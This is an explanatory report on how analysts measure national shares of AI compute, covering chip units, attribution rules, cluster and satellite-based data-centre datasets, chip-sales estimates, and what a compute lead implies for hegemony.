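# National shares of AI compute as a measure of international power and hegemony risk

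## AI compute, national shares and hegemony

AI compute is the capacity of the specialised chips that train and run artificial intelligence systems. A country's share is the part of the world total that belongs to it under some counting rule. Analysts and officials cite these shares as a sign of which country leads in AI and whether one state is pulling away from the rest. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, reports that the United States hosted around 75% of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025. It also concludes that the countries that host the data centres will shape who controls AI, and that authoritarian states that pulled ahead could use AI to gain military dominance abroad. Whether one percentage can support such broad conclusions about world order depends on how people count the chips and on what a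 lead in chips enables a country to do.

### What the chips do, and why analysts count them

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a computer multiplies and adds to turn an input into an output. AI chips do many of these operations at once. In training, thousands of linked chips repeatedly run examples through the model, measure its errors and adjust the weights, often for weeks. In inference, or running the finished model, the weights stay fixed and the chips compute a reply to each request one fragment of text (a token) at a time. Training compute limits how capable a model a developer can build, while inference compute limits how many people can use the model and how long it can work on each problem.

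Skilled researchers, data and algorithms also matter, but they are harder to add up than chips, which are physical objects that can be in only one place at a time. Nearly all leading-edge AI chips are made by a single company, TSMC, mostly in Taiwan, and the five largest chip designers had shipped roughly 20 million of them by late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from a research group that tracks AI hardware. Most of these companies report revenue to investors, and chips that cross a border leave customs records. Algorithms can spread without such records. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) points out that OpenAI's announcement of its reasoning model o1, which included a graph of performance against computing effort, was enough to make similar systems much easier for others to build. Data is just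 as easy to copy, and a headcount of researchers counts a beginner the same as the inventor of a new training method.

Compute is the input that can be quantified, but it is not necessarily the most important one, and even the estimates of compute are uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database built from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports, gives 90% confidence intervals that mostly span a factor of about two, because chip companies do not consistently disclose what they sell.

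### Units

Engineers rate a chip's speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation is a single multiplication or addition. The rating means little without the precision, which is the number of bits the chip uses to store each number. Halving the precision roughly doubles the speed, so a chip's 8-bit rating can be twice its 16-bit rating. Developers have taken advantage of this speedup, and common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4.

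To add up different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024:

$$\text{H100e} = \text{number of chips} \times \frac{\text{peak 8-bit speed of the chip}}{\text{peak 8-bit speed of an H100}}$$

Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. Amazon's Trainium2 counts as about two-thirds of an H100. The conversion is less certain for Huawei's Ascend 910C, the main Chinese rival, because no 8-bit rating has been published. You, Somala and Edelman (2025), in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, assumed that its 8-bit speed is about twice its 16-bit speed. On that assumption, the roughly 600,000 chips they estimate for 2025 count as 460,000 H100e, or about 0.77 each. Part of China's total therefore depends on a reasonable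 but unconfirmed assumption about the chip's speed.

Some forecasts instead use B300-equivalents, which measure compute relative to Nvidia's newer and faster B300 chip and so give smaller totals for the same hardware. Epoch AI has also used Total Processing Performance, which is a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the bit width. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 2,000 trillion at 8 bits has the same score at both bit widths. For most chips, the choice of unit makes little difference.

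### What peak speed leaves out

The larger problem is that all of these units measure a chip's rated performance, which can differ from its performance in use. Nvidia's H200 and H100 each count as exactly 1 H100e because they have the same processor, but the H200 has more and faster memory. It delivers up to 1.9 times the H100's output when running Meta's Llama 70B model, according to *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an analysis by the investment firm Wing VC. The difference comes from memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data from its memory. The chip has to read the model's weights from memory to produce each new token, and its arithmetic units wait while it does. Training reuses the same weights across many examples at once, so arithmetic is usually the limit. Epoch AI therefore regards its H100e conversions as most accurate for training.

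Bandwidth is also an incomplete measure. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) describes how AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks in many steps, can run out of memory capacity while both the arithmetic units and the memory channel are underused. Once that limit is removed, the links between chips become the next constraint. The usual bandwidth measure also doesn't capture some chip designs. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* reports that Groq's LPU keeps its memory on the chip and so has zero bandwidth to the separate memory modules that analysts normally track, yet it moves data at 150 terabytes per second, about 15 times the rate of an Nvidia B200.

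Software also matters. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. Chips also vary in utilisation, the fraction of their peak speed that they achieve on real work. Utilisation falls when chips wait for data or for one another, and it is zero for chips that have not been installed. Epoch AI's sales figures cover chips that have been delivered and are ready to install, whether or not they are in use.

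AI systems' performance in practice can differ widely from their specifications on paper. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI systems, replays real coding-agent sessions to measure how many agents a machine can serve at once per megawatt of power. The trade site Forkast reported that Nvidia's GB300 system served 91,507 agents per megawatt, about 20 times the figure for the H200, with each agent receiving at least 20 tokens per second. Peak operations per watt on leading chips improve by only about 40% a year. AMD's MI355X served 3,551 agents per megawatt, although the testers set up that machine themselves and AMD might have achieved a better result.

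The same divergence appears in world totals. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) proposed an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as the usual FLOP/s. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents, measured with this index, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

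Such errors don't cancel out in national shares, because countries have different mixes of chips and don't use them equally well. The mixes differ most between the rivals that people care most about. Suppose one country has 8 million H100e and another has 1 million, a compute gap of 8 to 1. If the first gets 40% of peak speed from its chips and the second only 25%, because of poorer software, the gap in useful work is nearly 13 to 1. If the second country's chips had unusually good memory for their speed, the compute gap would instead overstate the gap in useful work for inference.

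### Shares, and whose chips they are

The share itself is a simple fraction:

$$\text{share of country } i = \frac{\text{AI compute of country } i}{\text{AI compute of the world}}$$

A country's share of AI compute is the same in H100e or B300e because the unit cancels. But if a dataset contains most American chips and few Chinese ones, the American share will be too high however carefully its compilers measured each chip. The world total, which is the denominator, is itself an estimate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put it above 15 million H100e in January 2026.

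A country's share can also be of the stock, meaning everything installed at a date, or of the flow, meaning what was added over a period. The two shares diverge quickly when compute grows this fast. The world's stock tripled during 2025, according to the estimate in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. A country that only doubled its stock that year would have lost a third of its share.

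The formula doesn't specify which country a chip counts towards. For example, a data centre in Malaysia might be full of Nvidia chips that a US cloud company owns and a Chinese AI developer rents. Epoch AI notes that US export controls generally permit Chinese customers to rent chips abroad, subject to end-use restrictions and sanctions screening. There are four possible rules for assigning chips to countries.

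| Rule | Question | Country credited | What that country can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Where do the chips stand? | Malaysia | Regulate the site, cut its power, seize it |
| Owner | Where does the owner have its headquarters? | United States | Order the company to end the lease |
| User | Whose developer runs its work there? | China | Train a model and keep it |
| Supplier | Whose company designed the chips? | United States | Restrict further sales |

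The supplier rule is the most ambiguous of these. Nvidia designs the chips in the United States, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and the memory comes mostly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, so a rule based on manufacture would credit Taiwan. The supplier rule also measures something different from the others, because a supplier mainly controls the chips it has not yet sold. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. That comparison is relevant to how far China can supply itself, but it excludes the Nvidia chips already running there.

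One data centre barely changes a world total, so this example uses enough of them to hold 1 million H100e, in a world with 20 million. They are hosted in other countries, owned by the United States and used by China. Of the remaining 19 million, the United States hosts, owns and uses 14 million, China 2 million and everyone else 3 million. By host, the US share is 70% and the Chinese share 10%, a ratio of 7 to 1. By owner, the US share rises to 75% and the ratio to 7.5 to 1. By user, the US share is 70% again, but China's is 15% and the ratio falls to 4.7 to 1. These differences come entirely from which country is credited with the 1 million H100e, not from chips moving or errors in measurement.

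The right rule depends on the question being asked. The host and the owner matter for determining who could shut down a dangerous training run, while the user matters for predicting which country will have the best models next year. In the Malaysian case, the compute goes back to the American company when the lease ends, but the Chinese developer keeps the trained weights.

In practice the rules give quite different results, because most frontier developers do not own the chips they train on, as Epoch AI notes in its data on ownership, and because single companies hold so much compute. Google alone has roughly a quarter of global AI computing power, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, and under the owner rule all of it is American wherever it is located. Published claims do not always come with a stated rule. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Huawei Ascend Production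 Ramp* that the United States "controls" more than 70% of the world's deployed FLOPs, which could mean hosting, ownership or the power to cut off supply.

### From a lead in chips to hegemony

Hegemony is a position in which one state is so much stronger than the others that they cannot balance it. States ordinarily balance a stronger neighbour by arming themselves or allying with one another until no single state can dictate to the rest. Scholars of international relations call the result a balance of power. Hegemony therefore depends on the other states' combined strength, so the gap between the top two countries can be misleading. A state with 45% of some resource may have four times as much as the runner-up and still be weaker than a coalition of all the others.

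In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom set a stricter standard than hegemony with the term "decisive strategic advantage", which Forethought takes as its starting point. An actor has one when its technological and other advantages are large enough to let it achieve "complete world domination". A hegemon may not have one, because it might outproduce and outspend all its rivals combined and still be unable to conquer one that can retaliate with nuclear missiles.

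A large lead can be stable or growing. If two countries with a compute ratio of 7 to 1 both multiply their stock of chips by 2.5 every year, the ratio is still 7 to 1 after five years, although the difference in the number of chips has grown almost a hundredfold. If the leader multiplies its stock by 3 each year while the follower stays at 2.5, the ratio reaches about 17 to 1 after five years.

Neither curve shows whether a lead is irreversible. That depends partly on whether the follower could still build its own chip factories, buy or rent compute abroad, or copy the leader's methods. It also depends on whether the leader keeps buying chips, because a stockpile that isn't renewed soon stops being a lead. By Epoch AI's count, the median leading chip since 2017 dropped out of frontier training 3.9 years after its release.

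The argument linking national shares of AI compute to hegemony holds that chips give a country AI capability, that AI capability gives it economic and military strength, and that enough of that strength gives it dominance. Each of these steps can hold or fail independently of the others.

A country's total AI compute is a poor guide to the largest model it can train, because that also depends on who uses the chips and for what. Epoch AI found that the leading laboratories do not use most of the world's AI compute. If one country divided its compute evenly among ten developers, a rival with a fifth as much compute could match any of them by giving half of its total to a single developer.

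AI capability adds to national strength through the physical economy. AI supplies thinking, but most valuable goods also require factories, raw materials and manual labor, which are spread around the world. Forethought gives the example of American AI systems instructing German workers in German factories. The new machines would then be in Germany, and if the American AI companies competed with each other, much of the profit might stay there too.

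Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest of the world without attacking anyone, if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. The essay sets aside whether other countries would use force to prevent this. A government that expected to be permanently outmatched would have a reason to use force early, while it could still be effective.

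## Counting clusters and data centres

The most direct way to estimate a country's host share is to list the world's AI machines with their locations and add up their speeds by country. The Top500 has ranked supercomputers since 1993, but it omits most of the machines that matter for AI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) explains why.

Entry to the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers is voluntary, and owners who enter have to run LINPACK, a test in which the machine solves a very large set of linear equations. For a cloud company, that means taking an expensive system away from paying work and revealing its size to competitors. Chinese owners stopped submitting machines in 2022, presumably to avoid attracting American sanctions. LINPACK is also the wrong test for AI, because it uses 64-bit numbers and AI work mostly runs at 16 bits or fewer. Microsoft's Eagle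 is only about 1.3 times as fast as Japan's Fugaku on LINPACK but nearly 7 times as fast at 8 bits, because Fugaku has no graphics processors (GPUs, the most common kind of AI chip) or anything similar.

Adding up Top500 speeds by country therefore overstates the AI compute of countries with large government machines for science, and it undercounts whatever China has built since 2022. Researchers still use such totals. For example, Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov (2025), in *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing*, compared countries by their cumulative Top500 capacity from 1995 to 2024. They were studying scientific publishing, and many scientists use these machines, so the measure is easier to defend there than it would be for AI compute.

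### A list made for AI

Pilz and colleagues compiled their own list of systems from 2019 to early 2025. A system qualified if it was on a single campus, used chips suited to AI training and had at least 1% of the speed of the world's leading AI supercomputer when it began operating. As the leading systems grew, this threshold rose from below 1,000 H100e before August 2024 to 2,000 by March 2025. A threshold keeps the search manageable, but a rising one can undercount countries that build smaller sites. If one country builds a few giant sites while another opens many sites of 1,500 H100e each, the second country's new sites aren't counted once the threshold passes 1,500.

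The researchers ran web searches for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "H100 cluster", one 12-day window at a time, and searched separately for individual countries. The searches returned more than 20,000 web pages, and a language model extracted names and chip counts from them. After merging duplicates, the researchers had about 2,500 possible systems, which people then checked by hand. The researchers also added Top500 machines with AI chips and clusters known from published training runs. They ended up with 825 entries and used 470 of them. The entries they dropped included 92 possible duplicates and 113 systems that existed only as plans.

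China needed a separate search, which two Chinese-language analysts carried out. The information they found was often hard to use. Some announcements leave out the type or number of chips, or give a speed without the numerical precision. Others give one total for a "computing zone" with several campuses, or only a number of server racks. Pilz and colleagues left their method for finding Chinese systems out of the paper because Chinese websites cited in earlier public reports had lost their content or begun serving malware. According to Epoch AI, the public version of the dataset omits names and links for Chinese systems and rounds their values to one significant figure. The precaution is understandable, but a reader with only the public file can't check the Chinese side of the comparison.

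In March 2025 the United States hosted about 75% of the performance in the dataset and China about 15%. Those shares are based on 16-bit speed, by which the American total was 4.8 times the Chinese one. In H100e, the same systems come to 850,000 for the United States and 110,000 for China, or 7.7 to 1. (Pilz and colleagues write "almost 9 times", which doesn't quite match either pair of rounded figures.) Switching to H100e therefore increases the ratio by more than half. The H100e conversion uses each chip's speed at the lowest precision it supports. The most likely explanation for the wider gap is that many Chinese systems use chips that are no faster at 8 bits than at 16, or have owners who published only a 16-bit figure.

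The dataset's figures for change over time are less reliable than its snapshot of national shares. China's share rises from about 20% at the start of 2019 to about 40% at the start of 2022, then falls. Pilz and colleagues say they are unsure whether this was a real trend or an artefact of limited data.

The researchers' own figures give good reason to suspect that China's apparent rise is an artefact. At the end of 2021 the dataset included $1.88 \times 10^{19}$ 16-bit FLOP/s in China. A single machine, Sunway OceanLight, supplied $5.95 \times 10^{18}$ of that, nearly a third. Few details about OceanLight are public, and the researchers hesitated over whether to count its processors as AI chips, because the processors mainly do the work of ordinary CPUs. Leaving OceanLight out would cut China's share from 40% to about 31%, so close to half of the apparent rise depends on how one machine is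 classified.

### How unequal coverage shifts a share

Pilz and colleagues estimate that they captured only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, but they believe the distribution is "broadly representative". If they are right, the low coverage does little harm. A list that catches 15% of every country's compute gives the correct shares, apart from luck. The trouble starts when it catches more of one country's compute than another's:

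$$\text{true share of country } i = \text{observed share of country } i \times \frac{\text{overall coverage}}{\text{coverage of country } i}$$

The table below starts from the observed shares of 75% for the United States, 15% for China and 10% for everyone else. It holds coverage at 15% for everyone else and varies coverage for the United States and China within the paper's range.

| US coverage | Chinese coverage | True US share | True Chinese share | Compute gap |
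|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15% | 75% | 15% | 5 to 1 |
| 20% | 10% | 63% | 25% | 2.5 to 1 |
| 10% | 20% | 84% | 8% | 10 to 1 |

The United States comes first in every row, but the size of its lead varies fourfold.

Pilz and colleagues compared their list with outside estimates in several ways, and the comparisons don't agree on which row is nearest the truth. The list covers 20 to 37% of all Nvidia H100s but less than 4% of Google's own chips, called TPUs. Since Google is American, that gap makes the US share too low. They also counted none of the roughly 1 million H20s, a chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. They had found about 30,000 that the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek probably owns, but left them out because they weren't sure the chips were all in one place. An H20 has about one-seventh of an H100's raw speed, so a million of them would come to around 140,000 H100e, more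 than the dataset's total for China. Some of those H20s may be in Chinese systems that are on the list but whose chip type isn't known.

The comparison by company looks worse for the Chinese data. The list includes roughly a fifth of the chips that public reports attribute to six American companies combined, but only 8,000 of the 540,000 attributed to ByteDance and Tencent, or 1.5%. Using these rates to scale up each country's total would give China more AI compute than the United States, which is very hard to reconcile with what else is known about chip supply. Pilz and colleagues caution that nobody can verify the public reports, and that the comparison leaves out Chinese systems known only by their total speed.

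The best check on China suggests instead that the list covers more of China's computing than of the world's. The market research firm IDC publishes an estimate of all 16-bit computing in China, and the list contained 20% of it at the end of 2024. Worldwide, the list contained only about 9 to 12% of the AI chips produced. If both numbers were right, the formula would cut China's share from 15% to about 8%. This calculation is rough because the Chinese rate measures computing speed while the worldwide rate counts chips, and the list contains a disproportionate number of fast chips. There was no equivalent of the IDC estimate for the United States, so the claim that coverage is similar in the two countries rests on a fairly good estimate for China and a patchwork of evidence for the United States.

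The IDC figures also undermine the trend since 2022. Between the end of 2023 and the end of 2024, Chinese compute in the list grew 3.5-fold, while IDC's total grew only 1.7-fold. Half of the apparent growth came from the list covering a larger share of existing compute.

In a small sample, a single site can also noticeably change the result. In March 2025 the largest system, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, had 200,000 chips and slightly more 16-bit speed than all the Chinese systems in the dataset combined. If the researchers had missed it, the American lead in H100e would have been 5.9 to 1 instead of 7.7 to 1.

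Epoch AI has since retired this dataset, which it had renamed GPU Clusters, and now sends readers to a newer one. Its page for the old data still gives the United States about three-quarters of "global GPU cluster performance". Bianchini and colleagues repeat the 75% and 15% as shares of global AI supercomputing power without mentioning that the sample covered a tenth to a fifth of that power, so readers can't tell that the figures come from a sample with uneven gaps.

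### From cooling fans to chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) made the replacement public in November 2025. The hub starts from buildings instead of announcements about machines. A modern AI data centre produces so much heat that its cooling equipment extends onto the roof or the surrounding ground, where satellites can photograph it. Rows of backup generators and an electrical substation help distinguish it from a warehouse.

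Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the analysts get from the photograph to a number of chips. They identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and their fans, and measure the fans. From the specifications of hundreds of commercial products they have worked out how much heat a unit of a given type and size can remove. Nearly all the power that goes into a computer comes out as heat, so cooling capacity gives an estimate of IT power, meaning the power available to the computing equipment:

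$$\text{IT power} = \frac{\text{capacity per cooling unit} \times \text{number of units}}{\text{cooling overhead}}$$

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. The number of chips is IT power divided by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network around it. Multiplying that number by the chip's speed gives H100e.

The first step, estimating a site's power, is usually fairly accurate. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts saw seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, and their model gave 210.5 megawatts (MW) of cooling. The water flow listed in a permit document implies almost exactly the same figure. Where the analysts had another reference value for a site's power, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of it, although they had tuned the model partly on those cases. They think 80% of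 their power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Mistaking one kind of cooling for another can still make an estimate badly wrong. For a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, the model for cooling towers gave an impossible 1.5 gigawatts (GW) because the units were air-cooled condensers. Amazon's standard buildings can each hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside.

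The second step relies more on inference, because satellite images don't show what is in the racks. Unless the owner or a permit identifies the chips, Epoch AI assumes that a site holds whatever chips its owner was buying about three months before it opened, according to Epoch's separate estimates of chip sales and ownership. The count of sites is therefore not a fully independent check on those estimates.

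### Huawei's site at Horinger

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI sites, and estimates of its capacity depend on which buildings are judged to hold AI servers. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) excluded the northern zone because its roofs have too few cooling towers for AI servers. They then used a model to estimate the IT power of the four remaining buildings, which have dense cooling, at 286 MW.

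Cottier and Bye concluded from images that three of the four buildings were running. One image showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, several fans had coloured "ghosts", which appear because a satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment and the blades move in between.

The chip count is based on estimates of Huawei's sales and assumes a four-month delay between sale and installation. It comes to about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, which together equal 81,000 H100e, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The 910Cs would be about 11% of all those Huawei had sold, which is believable for a flagship site.

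The final figure also appears to assume that some racks are empty. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the database entry for the site, puts IT power at 170 MW for the three running buildings and projects 216 MW once the fourth opens, well below the 286 MW that the cooling implies. The difference matches an adjustment for empty racks, since about 76% of racks in the wider Horinger development area are reportedly occupied and 76% of 286 is 217. Huawei's own halls could be fuller or emptier than the district average.

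Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger has about 7% as much compute as Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. In late November 2026, Epoch AI listed Colossus 2 at 1,112,000 H100e. Days later it listed the site at 1,475,000 H100e, which lowers Horinger's percentage to 5.5%. The increase of 363,000 H100e was more than four times Horinger's total operating compute. Even the top of Horinger's confidence interval is less than a tenth of the newer figure for Colossus 2.

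Horinger has almost 14% of Colossus 2's capacity in megawatts but only 5.5% in H100e, because Colossus 2 gets about 1,180 H100e from each megawatt and Horinger about 480. If Horinger secretly used chips as efficient as Colossus 2's, its 170 MW would support around 200,000 H100e, and its roofs would look the same. Counting fans is a good way to measure electricity, but estimates of the compute gap between China and the United States depend at least as much on the assumption about chips.

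The gap between two sites also doesn't measure the gap between two countries. Horinger isn't China's largest site. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates 123,000 H100e at another site in Inner Mongolia, with chips that ByteDance possibly owns. A country can also have a lot of compute in sites too small to appear on a list of the largest.

### Host shares from the new database

The newer database covers far more of the world than the old one. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts its coverage in September 2026 at 44% of global AI compute, across 86 sites. By 3 December, Epoch AI had raised the estimate to 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The interval is wide partly because the world total, which comes from chip sales, is uncertain.

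Better coverage narrows the possible error but can still leave a wide range. Suppose that four-fifths of the compute in a database is American and nothing is known about the rest of the world's compute. If the database covers 15% of the world's compute, the true US share could be anywhere from 12% to 97%. At 46% coverage, the range is 37% to 91%. The missing compute is unlikely to be all American or all foreign, but an estimate of 80% depends heavily on the assumption that the database is representative.

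Epoch AI's sample is unrepresentative by design. It accepts smaller sites outside the United States than inside it, to give a more balanced picture of the world, and this raises the foreign share of the database. Differences in visibility lower that share. American local governments often publish building and air-quality permits that reveal sites and their planned size, while many other governments don't, and Chinese substations are often inside buildings, which hides them from satellites. Sites under 100 MW are easy to miss anywhere, and together they could hold a significant amount of compute. Nobody knows the net effect, so adding up the database by country would not give a sound host share.

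Company announcements alone can't fill the gaps. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared public claims with images of two sites, a data centre in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and xAI's Colossus, and found inconsistencies. It also notes that substations in hot, dry countries such as the UAE may be indoors, so search patterns learned from American sites won't always work abroad. Its author, who had contributed to Epoch AI's project, is more optimistic about satellites than Heim and Pilz, two of the researchers behind the older dataset. Heim and Pilz had argued in 2024 that the number of chips, their type and their power use are all hard to determine from images.

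### A ranking that counted plans

Careless use of the older list led to a serious error in *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, in which TRG Datacenters, a data-centre company, ranked countries by total AI supercomputing power. The ranking put the United States first with 39.7 million H100e and the UAE second with 23.1 million, followed by Saudi Arabia, South Korea, France and India. China came seventh, with 400,000.

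These totals cannot be right for 2025. TRG's top ten countries add up to about 79 million H100e, but Epoch AI estimates that the whole world had just over 15 million in January 2026. TRG's article also credits the UAE with only about 188,000 AI chips. To reach the country's total, each chip would need the computing power of more than 120 H100s, while Nvidia's B300 has that of about 2.5.

TRG's figure for the UAE matches, to within rounding, the 23 million H100e total of entries that Epoch AI's data marks as planned. The largest entry, at 20 million, is the second phase of a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, planned for 2030. Epoch AI describes this number as a very rough estimate from the stated power capacity. Two phases of Stargate UAE add about 2.8 million, and a cluster for Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 adds 55,000. The total probably counts some capacity twice, because Epoch AI's notes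 describe Stargate UAE as part of the larger campus. The chip count is strangely low because the 5 GW campus has an estimated speed but no number of chips, so it added 20 million to the H100e total and nothing to the chip count.

The other countries' totals also depend on proposed or rumoured sites. South Korea's 5.1 million H100e all comes from one proposed 3 GW site. The American total can be reproduced only by including another 20 million H100e from a rumoured Meta campus that Epoch AI had marked "Unlikely".

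Pilz and colleagues removed planned systems before calculating their shares, but TRG's article doesn't mention removing them. Leaving them in changed the order of countries as well as the totals. In TRG's figures, China has 0.5% of the top ten's compute and the UAE has 29%. Gulf states and American companies announce very large projects years ahead, while Chinese owners have reasons to keep quiet about theirs, so a list that includes plans will tend to favour countries whose projects are publicized.

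### Counting cloud regions instead

Researchers can avoid estimating chip numbers by counting something that companies publish. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), an Oxford study by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, looks at cloud regions, which are groups of data centres that a cloud provider sells as one location. Providers tell customers which chips they can rent in each region. The study sorts the regions by the territory they stand on, the provider's home country and the chip maker's home country, which correspond to the host, owner and supplier rules.

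Sorting the same regions by location, provider and chip designer shows where the three rules give different results. American and Chinese companies run most of the regions, including many in other countries, so a government can host AI chips and still depend on a foreign provider and a foreign chip designer. The method also excludes planned capacity, since customers can't rent it yet.

A cloud region with 500 H100s counts the same as one with 50,000, so the results can show which countries have some AI compute for rent but not what share of world compute each has. They also exclude clusters that companies keep for their own use.

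## Counting chips by owner and by user

Researchers who can't find every data centre can count chips from sales. Most chip designers report their revenue to investors, so a sales count includes chips in data centres that satellite analysts have missed. Researchers divide revenue by price to get the number of chips, convert that number into compute in H100e, and use evidence about the buyers to assign the compute to owners. They then estimate which AI developers use it. In 2026, Epoch AI launched datasets of this kind on chip sales (January), owners (April) and users (September).

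### From revenue to chips

Nvidia's chips make up over 60% of the world's AI compute, by Epoch AI's estimate, so the ledger depends mostly on Nvidia's accounts. Every quarter the company reports its "compute" revenue, which covers chips and servers but leaves out most networking equipment. That revenue came to $102.3 billion in the fiscal year ending in January 2025, up from $11.3 billion two years earlier. Epoch AI subtracts a few per cent for software and cloud services, splits the rest among chip models using executives' comments to investors, and divides each part by an estimated price:

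$$\text{chips of model } m = \frac{\text{compute revenue} \times \text{share of revenue from } m}{\text{average price of } m}$$

Nvidia doesn't publish the prices it charges, so Epoch AI collects them from journalists and analysts. For an H100 it uses a range of $27,000 to $35,000 in 2023, when the chips were scarce, and $22,000 to $30,000 in 2025. Modest differences in price have a large effect on the estimated number of chips. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's revenue outside China from the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) at about $126 billion, which works out to 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each or 5 million at $25,000.

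In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million Hoppers and 6 million of the newer Blackwells, excluding China. He counted the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell separately, so his figure amounts to 3 million Blackwell chips. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells for the same period, which is quite close for a method that starts from an income statement.

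The two errors do not cancel out in H100e because a Blackwell counts for about 2.5 times as much as a Hopper. The 300,000 extra Hoppers raise the total by 300,000 H100e, while the 460,000 missing Blackwells lower it by about 1.15 million. If Huang's figures are right, the model understated Nvidia's total by around 850,000 H100e, or somewhat less if many of the missing chips were weaker versions.

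Google's TPUs need an extra step. Google buys them through Broadcom, a chip company that reports its AI revenue but not what each customer pays per chip. Epoch AI estimates that Google spent about $12 billion on TPUs in 2025. To get a price, it adds up the cost of the silicon, memory, packaging and other parts, then allows for Broadcom's gross margin, the fraction of the price left after production costs:

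$$\text{price} = \frac{\text{production cost}}{1 - \text{gross margin}}$$

A TPUv7 that costs $5,000 to make would sell for $12,500 at a 60% margin. Epoch AI's median price estimate is $12,000, but one research firm put the price at $8,000. At that price, the same money would buy 50% more chips than at Epoch AI's median.

Amazon's Trainium2 shows how far off such estimates can be. Epoch AI first estimated that Amazon had about 2.5 million of the chips, based on two large campuses and guesses about what share of Amazon's fleet they held. In February 2026 Amazon announced that it had 1.4 million, and Epoch AI adopted that figure (Epoch AI, *Changelog*, 2026). The original estimate was 1.8 times Amazon's figure, outside the margin of roughly 1.5 times in either direction that Epoch AI gives for most of its figures. The correction removed 1.1 million chips from the database, or more than 700,000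 H100e at two-thirds of an H100 each.

Two months earlier, Epoch AI had raised its estimate of the TPUs' compute by 36%, but its estimate of the number of chips by only about 5%. Experts had advised that Google's production lines switch to new models faster than the analysts had assumed.

Huawei's chips are even harder to count because Epoch AI has no revenue breakdown to work from. It combines other analysts' estimates, which disagree. For 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis projected 653,000 Ascend 910Cs, the brokerage Bernstein 350,000 and Bloomberg about 300,000. The US Commerce Department gave a figure of 200,000 for Ascends of all kinds, though it may have meant only chips made entirely in China. Huawei's total can't be checked against a disclosure like Huang's or Amazon's. The count is therefore least reliable for China, where an error of a few hundred thousand chips makes the most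 difference to a comparison.

### Who bought the chips

When a company designs chips for itself, the owner is obvious. Epoch AI assigns every TPU sold through 2025 to Google and every Trainium to Amazon. Nvidia has many more customers. The largest are the hyperscalers, the biggest data-centre companies: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Nvidia tells investors that roughly half its data-centre revenue comes from its largest cloud customers, but it doesn't always include Meta in that group.

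Epoch AI uses financial analysts' estimates to divide this revenue among the companies. In 2024 Microsoft accounted for about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, Meta for 11%, and Amazon and Google for 8% each. Epoch AI compared these shares with the companies' capital expenditure, their spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers. If Meta had stayed at 11% in 2025, Nvidia's share of Meta's capital expenditure would have fallen while Meta was spending heavily on AI. That seemed unlikely, so the analysts raised Meta's share to about 13%.

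A share of Nvidia's revenue is also not quite a share of its chips, because the largest buyers pay less. If the hyperscalers make up a fraction $h$ of the market and get a discount $d$, their number of chips per dollar exceeds the market average by the factor

$$\frac{1 - hd}{1 - d}$$

If hyperscalers make up half the market and get a 10% discount, the factor is 0.95 divided by 0.90, or about 1.06. Leaving out the discount would make the estimate of their Nvidia chip holdings about 5% too low.

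For a few companies, Epoch AI can estimate chip holdings from power capacity instead of revenue. CoreWeave, the largest "neocloud" (a company whose main business is renting out AI chips), disclosed 250,000 chips and 360 MW of capacity at the end of 2024, and after that disclosed only its megawatts. From these figures and Nvidia's sales mix, Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave owned 852,000 H100e at the end of 2025, including chips waiting for installation. As a check, Epoch AI calculated that the installed chips would have earned $4.93 billion in 2025 at typical rental prices, compared with CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

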